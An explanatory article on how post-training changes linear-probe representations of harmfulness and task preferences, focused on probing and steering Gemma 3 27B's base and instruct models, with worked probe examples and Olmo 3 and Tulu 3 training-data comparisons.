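# How post-training changes linear representations of harmfulness and preferences across task domains

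## Post-training, linear probes and three ways a representation can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, it learns to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and give the kind of answer that people prefer. Users can see how post-training changes the model's behaviour, but it is harder to see how it changes the model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers study these changes largely with linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict some property of the input from those vectors.

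In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report on Google's Gemma 3 27B, linear probes predicted the model's choices between tasks better after post-training than before, and the improvement was largest on safety-related topics, mathematics and coding. Explaining this pattern depends on understanding what post-training consists of and what a probe can measure.

### From base model to instruct model

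A base model is the network as pretraining leaves it. For a prompt x, it defines the probability of a whole continuation y as a product over tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Given a question, a base model may answer it or list more questions, since both are plausible text. Some base models, however, have already trained on instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are all public. The Olmo 3 base models first train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. They then train on 100 billion tokens in a "midtraining" stage, where the developers included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A comparison that starts from such a base model misses any effect the instruction data had during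 midtraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a narrower set of text: prompts paired with answers that someone considers good. It raises the probability of each token in those answers, so the model learns by imitation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this off-policy learning because the text comes from outside the model and may include things the model would not yet write by itself. SFT can change a model's internal features substantially. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared features before and after training and found that the fine-tuned model had many features almost unique to it and had lost a considerable share of the original ones.

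In preference training, a human or a judge model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Developers can fit a separate reward model to these judgements and train the language model to score well on it. They can also skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, as direct preference optimization (DPO) and its variants do. How much preference training changes a model depends on the model's state after SFT. In the experiments in *Value Drifts* (2025), DPO strongly amplified stances the fine-tuned model already favoured, but moved it only partway towards stances it did not favour.

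In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, in mathematics and coding, from a mechanical check, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests. A score for the final result doesn't measure the wording of the steps before it, which may be why the internal changes tend to be small. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed the same features through 13 checkpoints of one such run. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes grew with depth. The largest shift in a feature's average activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27.

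Distillation trains one model on the output of a stronger one. For small reasoning models, this usually means SFT on text the stronger model wrote. DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned several existing base models on 800,000 samples it had curated with its reasoning model R1. The answers in such a dataset are long and come from a model that behaves quite differently, so the smaller model has more to imitate than in an ordinary set of demonstrations.

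A released instruct model has often gone through several of these stages. Olmo 3's went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Comparing the base and instruct models therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages, and intermediate checkpoints are needed to determine what each stage changed.

### The residual stream and three kinds of probe

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. At layer ℓ:

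x_ℓ = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates at every token and layer. Anyone training a probe has to pick a layer and a token.

The choice of token matters because information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so only a vector at the end of a prompt can draw on the whole request. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the prompt to look for a truthfulness direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over the last eight tokens. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the special token that closes a message in the chat format. This token is a poor fit for base models, which have had little or no training on chat markers. But if a comparison uses different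 tokens for the base and post-trained models, any difference it finds may partly reflect the choice of token rather than the post-training.

Researchers usually try many layers and keep the best. They should choose it on data that they do not use for the final score, or the score will overstate the probe's accuracy. The best layer for reading a property may not be the best one for intervening on it. In Gemma 3 27B, Gilg and colleagues found that prediction across topics peaked at layer 32 and that intervention worked best at layer 23.

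Researchers in this field rely almost entirely on three probes. Each multiplies the coordinates of an activation x by weights w and adds the results to get a single number, the dot product w · x.

Logistic regression suits yes-or-no labels. It turns the score into a probability,

P(harmful | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)),

and training looks for the weights w and offset b that give the true labels the highest probability, less a penalty for large weights.

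Ridge regression suits numerical targets, such as a utility μ that records how strongly a model favours a task. The prediction is w · x + b, and training minimises

Σᵢ (μᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where α sets the price of large weights.

The difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation at all. It is

d = (mean activation of harmful requests) − (mean activation of harmless requests),

and d · x serves as the score.

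The penalties are there because the activations have many more coordinates than there are training prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts, with activations of between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates. When coordinates outnumber examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of the examples, including a random one. Accuracy on the training prompts is then no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, and only testing it on prompts it has not seen can show whether it has found one or memorised the labels. A stricter check, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses at length, is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

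### Six activations, a direction and a score

Suppose a model's residual stream has two coordinates instead of thousands. Three harmful requests produce the activations (4, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 1), and three harmless ones produce (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The harmful mean is (3, 2) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), so the difference-of-means direction is d = (2, 1).

The score of an activation is twice its first coordinate plus its second. The harmful requests score 10, 9 and 5, and the harmless ones score 1, 2 and 6. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the exception is the 5 against the 6. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example, here a harmful request, scores higher than a random negative one. It is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

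AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 100 to all six would leave it at 0.89, but any threshold already set for calling a request harmful would no longer work. Even with the original scores, the natural threshold of 5.5, halfway between the class means, classifies only four of the six requests correctly.

For numerical targets the usual measure is the Pearson correlation between true values a and predictions p:

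r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ),

where a bar marks an average. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Predictions of 10, 20 and 30 for true utilities of 1, 2 and 3 give r = 1, because the measure ignores shifts and changes of scale. That is convenient for utilities, which have no natural zero or unit.

To compare two directions u and v, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

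cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.8 is strong agreement even though the angle is 37 degrees. A few coordinates of the residual stream also take very large values and can dominate the cosine. Tsatsos found that unscaled cosines for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were averaged, and got stable figures only after dividing every coordinate by its typical spread.

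The same measure, applied to whole activations, shows that some stages of post-training can change them much more than others. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with the models trained from them, prompt by prompt. The average cosine with the base model's activation was 0.9998 or higher for models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and between 0.79 and 0.96 for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

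The direction (2, −1) separates the six points perfectly, with the harmful requests scoring 6, 3 and 3 and the harmless ones −1, 2 and 2. A logistic regression with a weak penalty would find a perfect separator of this sort. The cosine between (2, −1) and (2, 1) is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, though both directions come from the same model, without any retraining. Two probes for the same property can therefore point in rather different directions because they were fitted by different methods, so a comparison across models has to use the same method for each.

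### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe that predicts harmfulness well shows that the activations carry information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data where every example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. A probe still learned to predict the property from the model's activations, so information can pass through a network without helping with the task.

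The probe may also be detecting something simpler than the property it is meant to measure. Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, and if a model favours mathematics, a probe can predict many of its choices just by detecting equations. To test for this, researchers train a text-only baseline on the same labels, using word counts or the output of a separate text-embedding model, and compare it with the probe. If the baseline does as well, the probe has shown nothing beyond what could be guessed from the prompt. If the baseline does worse, the property is easier to predict from the activations than from that representation of the text. The size of the margin depends on how good the baseline is, since a probe that beats word counts may still do worse than a strong embedding.

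Steering tests whether a model uses the direction a probe has found. During a run, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the probe's direction and α sets the strength, and observes how the model's behavior changes. The researcher can also remove the direction by replacing x with x − (x · v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length one. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between two tasks while they added the preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the typical activation size, the rate at which Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect, so the result depended on the direction and not only on the size of the change.

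Such results are good evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but weaker evidence of how it does so. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that an intervention can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because a model that behaves the same after a direction is removed may hold another copy of the information elsewhere.

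### Did the representation change?

The claim that post-training "changed the representation" of something can mean three different things, and each has its own measurement.

One way to test for a change is to train separate probes on the base and instruct models' activations, using the same inputs and labels. The base-instruct gap is the instruct probe's performance minus the base probe's. A positive gap means that post-training made the label easier to read off with a linear rule. The base model may still have had the information in a form that a linear probe misses, or at a different token. When the label is the instruct model's own preference, the comparison is also less even, because the base model's probe has to predict a different model's choices.

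Probe transfer tests whether the base model's probe still works on the post-trained model when its weights, offset and scaling are frozen. This matters in practice to anyone who monitors a model with a probe and would rather not collect labels again at every release.

To check whether a direction has turned, one can compute the difference-of-means direction in each model and take the cosine between the two. This only makes sense if the models share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts from the same problem, that two systems can carry out the same computation in different hidden coordinates. The angle would mean little between models trained from separate random starts. Post-training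 begins from the base model's weights, which makes the comparison reasonable, though nothing guarantees that the coordinates stay the same.

The six activations show how much the answers can differ. The table treats the original points as the base model's activations and applies three hypothetical kinds of post-training to them. Every probe uses the difference of means.

| What post-training does to the six points | AUC of a new probe | AUC of the old probe | Turn of the direction |
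|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0° |
| Moves each point halfway to its class mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0° |
| Moves the harmful points by (−1, 2) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 45° |
| Turns the whole plane by a right angle | 0.89 | 0.44 | 90° |

Tightening the two groups improves both the old and new probes without rotating the direction. Moving the harmful points by (−1, 2) rotates the direction by 45 degrees. The old probe's scores stay the same because the movement is perpendicular to (2, 1), so only a new probe can use the extra separation. Rotating the whole plane drops the old probe's accuracy to slightly below chance, but a new probe does as well as before. If the later layers rotated along with the plane, the model's behaviour would not change.

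So an old probe can still work well when the angle is large, and can be useless even when the base-instruct gap is zero. Even more elaborate methods, which search a fine-tuned model for new features, cannot yet distinguish a feature that training introduced from an old one whose direction has rotated, as Barez and colleagues note.

The answers also depend on which property the probe targets. Harmfulness and refusal, for example, are easy to confuse. Harmfulness is a property of a request, while refusal is something the model does, and a model can refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. The directions for harmfulness and refusal inside the model can therefore differ too, and post-training might change one without changing the other.

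A task preference is the model's choice of which of two tasks to carry out, such as writing a poem or proving a theorem. An answer preference is a judgement by a human or a judge model about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and it need not match what the model would choose.

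## Gemma 3 27B: predicting task preferences before and after post-training

Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3 27B in two versions, a base model and the instruct model made from it, so researchers can read the activations of both. Oscar Gilg used both in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a 2026 report from the MATS research programme. Gilg mainly wanted to know whether the instruct model has "evaluative representations", internal states that encode how much the model values something and help drive its choices. Gilg used the base model only for comparison, but this comparison measures how much easier the instruct model's preferences are to predict after post-training.

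### From choices to utilities

Gilg showed the instruct model two tasks in one prompt and told it to name its choice and then carry it out. The tasks were 10,000 prompts from five collections: real user messages to ChatGPT (WildChat), everyday instructions (Alpaca), competition mathematics (MATH), harmful requests (BailBench) and prompts that set one value against another (STRESS-TEST).

The method is adapted from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot. Those models only had to answer "A" or "B", whereas Gilg's model had to do the task it picked. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matters because people's stated preferences differ systematically from the choices they make when the consequences are real, and models may show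 the same difference.

Wang and colleagues ran their own forced-choice tests on 20 models, and each model had to start on the task it picked. The models agreed surprisingly well, with any two models' rankings of ten types of question typically correlating at about 0.79. They avoided questions with a high risk of harm, and were even more averse to questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Several models also had a large bias towards one of the two positions in the prompt, whatever the tasks were. Researchers can measure what a model tends to choose without settling whether it enjoys anything.

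To turn thousands of choices into one number per task, Gilg fitted a utility μ to each task so that

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If task A has a utility of 1.2 and task B has 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose A in roughly 79 trials out of 100. Equal utilities give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.98. Utilities of 11.2 and 10.4 would predict exactly the same choices as 1.2 and 0.4, since only the difference enters the formula.

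This is a simple form of a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of an option as something that varies from one occasion to the next. In *Utility Engineering*, each option's value follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the probability becomes

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ).

Gilg's formula is the case where the two variances add up to 1. If each task had a variance of 1, the same means of 1.2 and 0.4 would give a probability of only 0.71, because with more variance, the model would choose the task with the lower mean more often.

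Putting every task on one scale also greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. If A beats B 79% of the time and B beats C 79% of the time, the simple formula implies that A beats C about 95% of the time, even without a direct comparison. Ten thousand tasks form nearly 50 million pairs, but Gilg needed only about 15 comparisons per task. An algorithm from *Utility Engineering* selected the pairs, prioritizing tasks with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. Comparing tasks with very different utilities adds little information because the result is nearly certain in advance.

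The utilities were stable. When Gilg repeated the measurement three times with different random seeds, the new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. But a single scale doesn't capture every choice the model makes. Gilg estimates that the utilities predict the preferred task in only about 87% of pairs, which limits the accuracy of any probe trained on them.

Gilg then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the tasks into 12 topics. Gemma strongly preferred mathematics and fiction, and strongly avoided harmful requests and other topics related to safety. These large differences between topics make utilities easier to predict, but they also let a probe score well just by recognizing a task's topic.

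### Leaving one topic out

Gilg ran each task through the model by itself, with no second option and no mention of a choice, and recorded the residual stream at layer 31 of 62, at the marker that opens the model's turn. Gilg then rescaled every coordinate to the same spread and trained a ridge regression probe to predict the task's utility. Because the probe's input comes from a single task, it can't compare two tasks directly. If it works, the activations for an ordinary request already carry information about how the model would rank that request against others.

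For the test, Gilg fitted utilities for 4,000 new tasks from a separate round of choices, then used half of the tasks to set the ridge penalty and the other half to score the probe. The predicted utilities had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. Given two tasks, the probe identified the preferred one 77% of the time, compared with the ceiling of about 87%.

A probe could predict many of the model's choices just by recognising each task's topic, and this would also work on any new sample with the same mix of topics.

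The held-out-topic test removes most of this shortcut. Gilg trained the probe on 11 topics, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this with each topic left out in turn. When mathematics is left out, the probe has no training examples showing that the model likes mathematics problems, so it has to predict their utilities from whatever made tasks in the other 11 topics attractive or unattractive. The separation isn't perfect, because a coding exercise can resemble a mathematics problem, and training on one may help with the other. But the test is much harder than predicting new tasks from familiar topics, and the correlation for the instruct model's probe fell only from 0.86 to 0.82.

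### The same target for the base model

Gilg trained a second probe on the base model's activations, also at layer 31, the best layer for both models. This probe used the last token of the task instead of the turn marker, which complicates the comparison.

Both probes predict the instruct model's utilities. Gilg did not measure any choices by the base model, which might simply continue the choice prompt as text. The base probe therefore tests how well the base model's activations predict the instruct model's choices, and its score can't establish whether the base model has preferences of its own. The score could be low even if the base model does have preferences, because they might be quite different from the instruct model's.

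The base probe reached a correlation of 0.63, almost certainly on held-out topics. Gilg did not name the test, but gave the figure in a comparison of held-out-topic scores. Gilg also reported that the base probe's score dropped much more than the instruct probe's from familiar topics to new ones, so if 0.63 were the score on familiar topics, the gap between the two probes on new topics would be even larger than it appears.

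As a text-only baseline, Gilg trained the same kind of regression on embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the utilities on held-out topics. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in utilities that the predictions account for, after the best shift and rescaling. This share is about 67% for the instruct probe, 40% for the base probe and 12% for the encoder.

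The base model's correlation is therefore 0.19 lower than the instruct model's, a substantial gap, but much of the information was available before post-training. Gilg suggested two explanations for the base model's score. The first is that pretraining teaches a model to represent what the character it is writing as would value, and post-training then reuses these representations for the assistant. The second is that the base model has only descriptive features that happen to correlate with the instruct model's preferences. Similarly, an animal could have an internal state that tracks whether an action leads to food, without that state containing any desire to eat.

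A score of 0.63 fits both explanations. A later check gives some support to the second, because a much stronger text embedding scored close to the base model without using Gemma. The agreement between models that Wang and colleagues found also makes the score less surprising. If many models rank tasks similarly, part of what the base probe has to predict is common to modern chat models, and may depend on broad features of the tasks that any good language model represents.

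### The topics with the largest gaps

In Gilg's breakdown by topic, the gap between the base and instruct models was largest on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics, and coding. Gilg noted that post-training is known to focus on these areas.

The list includes mathematics, which is near the top of the instruct model's preference scale, and harmful requests, which are near the bottom. The base probe falls well short on both, so learning to avoid certain requests cannot fully explain the shortfall.

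Within a single topic, the correlation measures only how well a probe predicts differences between tasks, such as which harmful requests the model avoids more than others or which mathematics problems it likes best. Pearson correlation ignores shifts, so it doesn't measure whether the probe captures the low utilities of harmful requests as a group. A large gap in a topic means that post-training made the differences between tasks in that topic easier to read, but it may be weak evidence about the model's attitude to the topic as a whole.

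This result could mean that post-training sharpened the model's representation of these tasks, or that it created preferences that could not have been predicted from the base model's activations. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Gilg commented on the focus of post-training after seeing which topics had the largest gaps. Some task preferences also don't follow obviously from training. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to avoid real-estate work, and could see no clear cause for this in training. They also found that models preferred shorter versions of tedious tasks, even though developers often reward models for doing such tasks.

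### Changing what the model prefers

If a probe reads only a description of the task, its score shouldn't track changes in the model's preferences when the task stays the same. Gilg tested this with system prompts, which are instructions that set how a model should behave. Some told Gemma that it was passionate about cheese or hated it, and others did the same for cats, gardening, astronomy and four other subjects outside the probe's training topics.

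For each task, Gilg compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in its probe score. On tasks about the targeted subject, the two changes correlated at 0.95. Gilg then repeated the full measurement of utilities under each prompt. The new utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with the old ones, so the prompts had changed the model's preferences a great deal. The original probe, applied without retraining to activations recorded under the new prompts, predicted the new utilities at 0.63. (That this equals the base model's score is a coincidence.)

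A harder version used tasks that mixed a subject with an unrelated type of work, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. The system prompt might praise cheese and call mathematics tedious, or the reverse. Changes in choice and probe score still correlated at 0.88. A probe that had learned only to recognise mathematics would have given the problem a similar score under both prompts.

The probe was less reliable when the prompt described a whole character. Its predictions correlated with the preferences of a practical Midwesterner at 0.74 and a devotee of literature and beauty at 0.73, but with those of a villain at only 0.38. For a sadist, whose favourite topic was harmful requests, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.16. A probe trained on the villain reached 0.68 on the sadist, so the two characters shared something that the assistant's probe did not detect.

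These results are hard to explain if the instruct probe only detects topics. But they don't show that post-training is responsible, because Gilg didn't run the same tests on the base model. A base model can also write in the voice of someone who hates cheese, and its activations might shift similarly. The tests also cover only characters described in a prompt, and fine-tuning a character into the weights can have quite different effects.

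### What the later paper kept and changed

Gilg and colleagues rebuilt the experiment for a longer paper. Its October 2026 version uses 6,000 tasks across 14 topics. They trained the probes on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to choose the settings and kept 1,000 for testing. For Gemma, they moved the probe to layer 32 and to the token that closes the user's message. They also added Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba.

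| Activations or text used | Source | New tasks, familiar topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, instruct | Gilg | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | Gilg | not given | 0.63 |
| Small sentence encoder | Gilg | not given | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruct | Gilg and colleagues | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, instruct | Gilg and colleagues | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Gemma's scores barely changed despite changes to the number of tasks, the topics, the token and the layer. Qwen's preferences were even easier to predict, though its probe's score fell more on unfamiliar topics. The fitting and probing procedure had also worked on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in Gilg's first report.

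The paper reports no comparison with a base model. It neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier figure of 0.63 or the breakdown by topic, so the evidence for the base-instruct gap still comes from the first report. There is now considerably more evidence for the instruct probe.

Gilg and colleagues also replaced the small sentence encoder with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text-embedding model with about 8 billion parameters, compared with the earlier encoder's 22 million. The probes on both Gemma and Qwen outperformed it, by a wider margin on held-out topics than on familiar ones. This is better evidence than the earlier 0.35 that the activations contain information that a good text embedding lacks. The comparison may slightly disadvantage the probes, because the regression on the embeddings learns from the same utilities and a large embedding model may itself represent some of what makes a task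 attractive.

To test how much the probe depends on particular tasks, Gilg and colleagues removed each of the five collections in turn, refitted the utilities and trained a new probe. The new direction had a cosine similarity with the original of 0.96 without BailBench's harmful requests, 0.75 without the mathematics problems and 0.71 without Alpaca's everyday instructions. Removing BailBench should have a smaller effect, because it supplied only about 400 of the 4,000 training tasks, compared with about 1,000 each for the other two. Still, the direction does not depend on having harmful requests in the training set.

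Gilg and colleagues also looked for additional directions that predict preferences. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but performance on held-out topics collapsed after the first removal. Many directions in Gemma's activations can therefore predict preferences within a known mix of topics, but most depend on features of particular topics, and a single direction accounts for most of the predictive power that generalises to new topics.

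This may explain the base model's larger drop on new topics. Its activations may contain many topic-specific clues but a weaker version of the general direction, or none. Repeating the removals on the base model would test this directly, but the paper applies them only to the instruct model.

A probe at layer 2 of the instruct model already reached a correlation of about 0.6 on new tasks from familiar topics. Accuracy then rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35. The layer 2 score is another sign that simple features of the text can predict preferences fairly well when the topics are familiar.

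### Steering the choice between two tasks

In the first report, Gilg also took 300 pairs of tasks where Gemma's choice was uncertain and used the probe's direction to steer it towards one task and away from the other. At a strength of 3% of the typical activation size, this shifted the probability of a choice by about 17%. A random direction had no clear effect. Gilg described the evidence of causal influence as weak.

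Steering at layer 23 had a much stronger effect in the later paper, moving the model from almost never choosing a task to almost always choosing it. Gilg and colleagues tried 20 layers and found that steering worked well only between layers 17 and 26. It had almost no effect above layer 35, although probes could still decode the preference there. The first attempt used a direction from layer 31, where the probe predicts utilities best, which probably explains much of why its effect was modest.

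Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks, then measured the effect on 150 others. Some tasks appeared in both sets, and they chose the largest steering strength shown after seeing the results, so they call the range exploratory. Such choices can exaggerate a small effect, but they could hardly produce a change from about 1% to 99%. When the researchers steered only one of the two tasks, the effect was about half as large. For pairs of harmless tasks, nearly all of that effect came from making the model reject a task, and making it choose one was much harder.

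Although adding this direction can control Gemma's choices, the model can also choose without it. When the researchers removed it from the activations of every token, the model made the same choice as before in 98 to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement between 75 and 96%. Gilg and colleagues think the model most likely spreads the computation over many directions and so can do without this one. They also allow that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter.

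To trace where information about the choice goes next, the researchers ran the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the closing token of one prompt into the other. In one sample, this flipped the choice 84% of the time. The rate fell only to 75% when they renamed the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2, but to 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The closing token thus seems to carry information about both the preferred task and its position. Copying at a single layer worked best between layers 28 and 34, after the layers where steering the task tokens is effective.

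Anthropic found a related result in its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using directions for emotions. Its researchers had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. Activity along the emotion directions strongly predicted the choices. Adding a direction while the model read an option changed its preference for that option, and directions for pleasant emotions increased the preference. The researchers derived the directions from stories about emotions, so the link with preference did not come from fitting a probe to the model's choices.

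On Qwen-3.5-122B, the same kind of steering failed. At the layer that Gilg and colleagues tested most closely, the probe predicted utilities slightly better than Gemma's did at layer 23 (a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874). But steering at 5% of the typical activation size changed Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Five other layers did no better, and much stronger steering at the same layer never changed the choices by more than 17 points. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, which is too few to measure a small effect but enough to rule out one as large as Gemma's.

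Qwen-3.5-122B's architecture may partly explain why its preferences were far harder to steer than Gemma's. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and other researchers have found that steering with a single direction has weaker effects on large models of this kind. Methods that account for the routing might work better. Qwen's preferences were still easier to predict than Gemma's, so a rise in probe accuracy after post-training does not necessarily mean that the model relies more on the probe's direction.

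## Why the gap is larger for safety, mathematics and coding

The average gap between Gemma's two probes and its concentration in a few topics may have different causes. A factor that weakened the base probe equally on every topic would explain the average gap of 0.19, but not why the gap is largest for safety, mathematics and coding. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* attributes this pattern, in one sentence, to what post-training focuses on. Other explanations come from the discussion that followed, the report's appendices and the statistics of the correlation itself.

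### Post-training concentrates on these domains

If Gilg's suggestion is right, domains that receive more post-training should have larger gaps, and removing a domain's post-training data should shrink its gap more than the gaps in other domains.

Google has not published a breakdown of Gemma 3's post-training data by domain, so the nearest check is on models with public data. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents a post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and Ettinger and colleagues do the same for Olmo 3. Before its ordinary SFT, Olmo 3's instruct model went through another round of SFT on long written-out reasoning, called Think SFT. Adding up the datasets in each domain gives these shares of the prompts:

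| Training stage | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, SFT | 36% | 15% | 12% |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 8% | 3% | 15% |
| Olmo 3 7B, Think SFT | 42% | 30% | 4% |
| Olmo 3, Instruct SFT | 13% | 15% | 5% |
| Olmo 3, Instruct DPO | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Olmo 3, Instruct reinforcement learning | 37% | 12% | none |

The mathematics figure for Think SFT includes some science questions. All the shares count prompts, so they understate domains with long answers.

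Mathematics and code take up much of the data, which fits Gilg's suggestion, but safety takes up far less. In Olmo 3's Instruct SFT, logic puzzles and similar reasoning exercises supply about 22% of the prompts, more than four times safety's share. Volume alone therefore doesn't explain why safety is near the top of Gilg's list. A small number of safety examples could have a large effect because they teach the model to decline requests that a base model would continue.

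More data in a domain doesn't always push the model further in the intended direction. Safety's share of the Tulu 3 prompts rose from SFT to DPO, but the 8B model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2. Ettinger and colleagues saw scores on code benchmarks fall when they added code prompts to a preference mix. They found that DPO depends heavily on the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers, which the prompt's domain doesn't determine.

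*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested Olmo 3 7B at every training stage with 43,960 questions, each of which implicitly required a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. A judge model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers fitted a ranking from these scores, much as Gilg fitted utilities to choices. The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during SFT, then fell during DPO.

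The two rounds of SFT contained similar numbers of safety prompts, about 90,000 and 110,000, yet the ranking changed much more in the second. The ranking changed least in the stages with the most mathematics, but this is weak evidence about the effect of mathematics because the questions are subjective and would probably miss a new preference for algebra. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning changed little because all its rewards came from mechanical checks. But Ettinger and colleagues report that about 29% of the prompts in that stage were general chat, which a judge model scored, so this can't be the whole reason.

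Training in one domain can also change a model's values in another. Fine-tuning Olmo on buggy code lowered some of its safety-related values, even though the prompts were ordinary coding requests. A large gap on safety topics might therefore partly come from data that no one would label as safety data.

Given the published training mixes, Gilg's explanation is plausible for mathematics and coding but incomplete for safety. Since Olmo 3's data and checkpoints are public, researchers could repeat the SFT stages without the safety prompts, measure the new model's choices and see whether the gap closes on harmful requests but not on mathematics. Olmo is a harder case for the claim about mathematics, because much of its specialised training comes before SFT. Midtraining alone raised the 7B base model's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. If exposure to mathematics makes preferences about it readable,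 Olmo's base probe should already do well on mathematics.

### The two probes read different tokens

Gilg probed the instruct model at the turn marker and the base model at the last token of the task. When a commenter asked whether the comparison was fair to the base model, Gilg added that even if the instruct probe still outperformed the base probe with better-matched tokens, post-training might only have taught the model to gather information at the boundary between turns.

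An instruct model's first words depend on what kind of request it has received, so it is useful for that information to be gathered at the boundary between the request and the response, the last point before the model starts writing. A base model at the end of a task predicts whatever text might follow, perhaps another exercise from the same worksheet. It might represent everything relevant to the instruct model's preferences, but spread over the task's tokens.

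Gilg and colleagues later compared probes at several positions in the instruct model. Probes at three tokens around the boundary scored within 0.01 of one another, while a probe on the average of the task's tokens did visibly worse. Preference information is therefore easier to read at the boundary, at least in that model. They did not repeat the comparison on the base model, where the average might do better than the last token.

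This could account for much of the average gap. Explaining why the gap differs between topics requires a further assumption, such as that the last token summarizes a mathematics problem or a program less well than a short factual question. That seems possible for long prompts. If it is true, the gap should be about the same in every topic when prompts have similar length and format.

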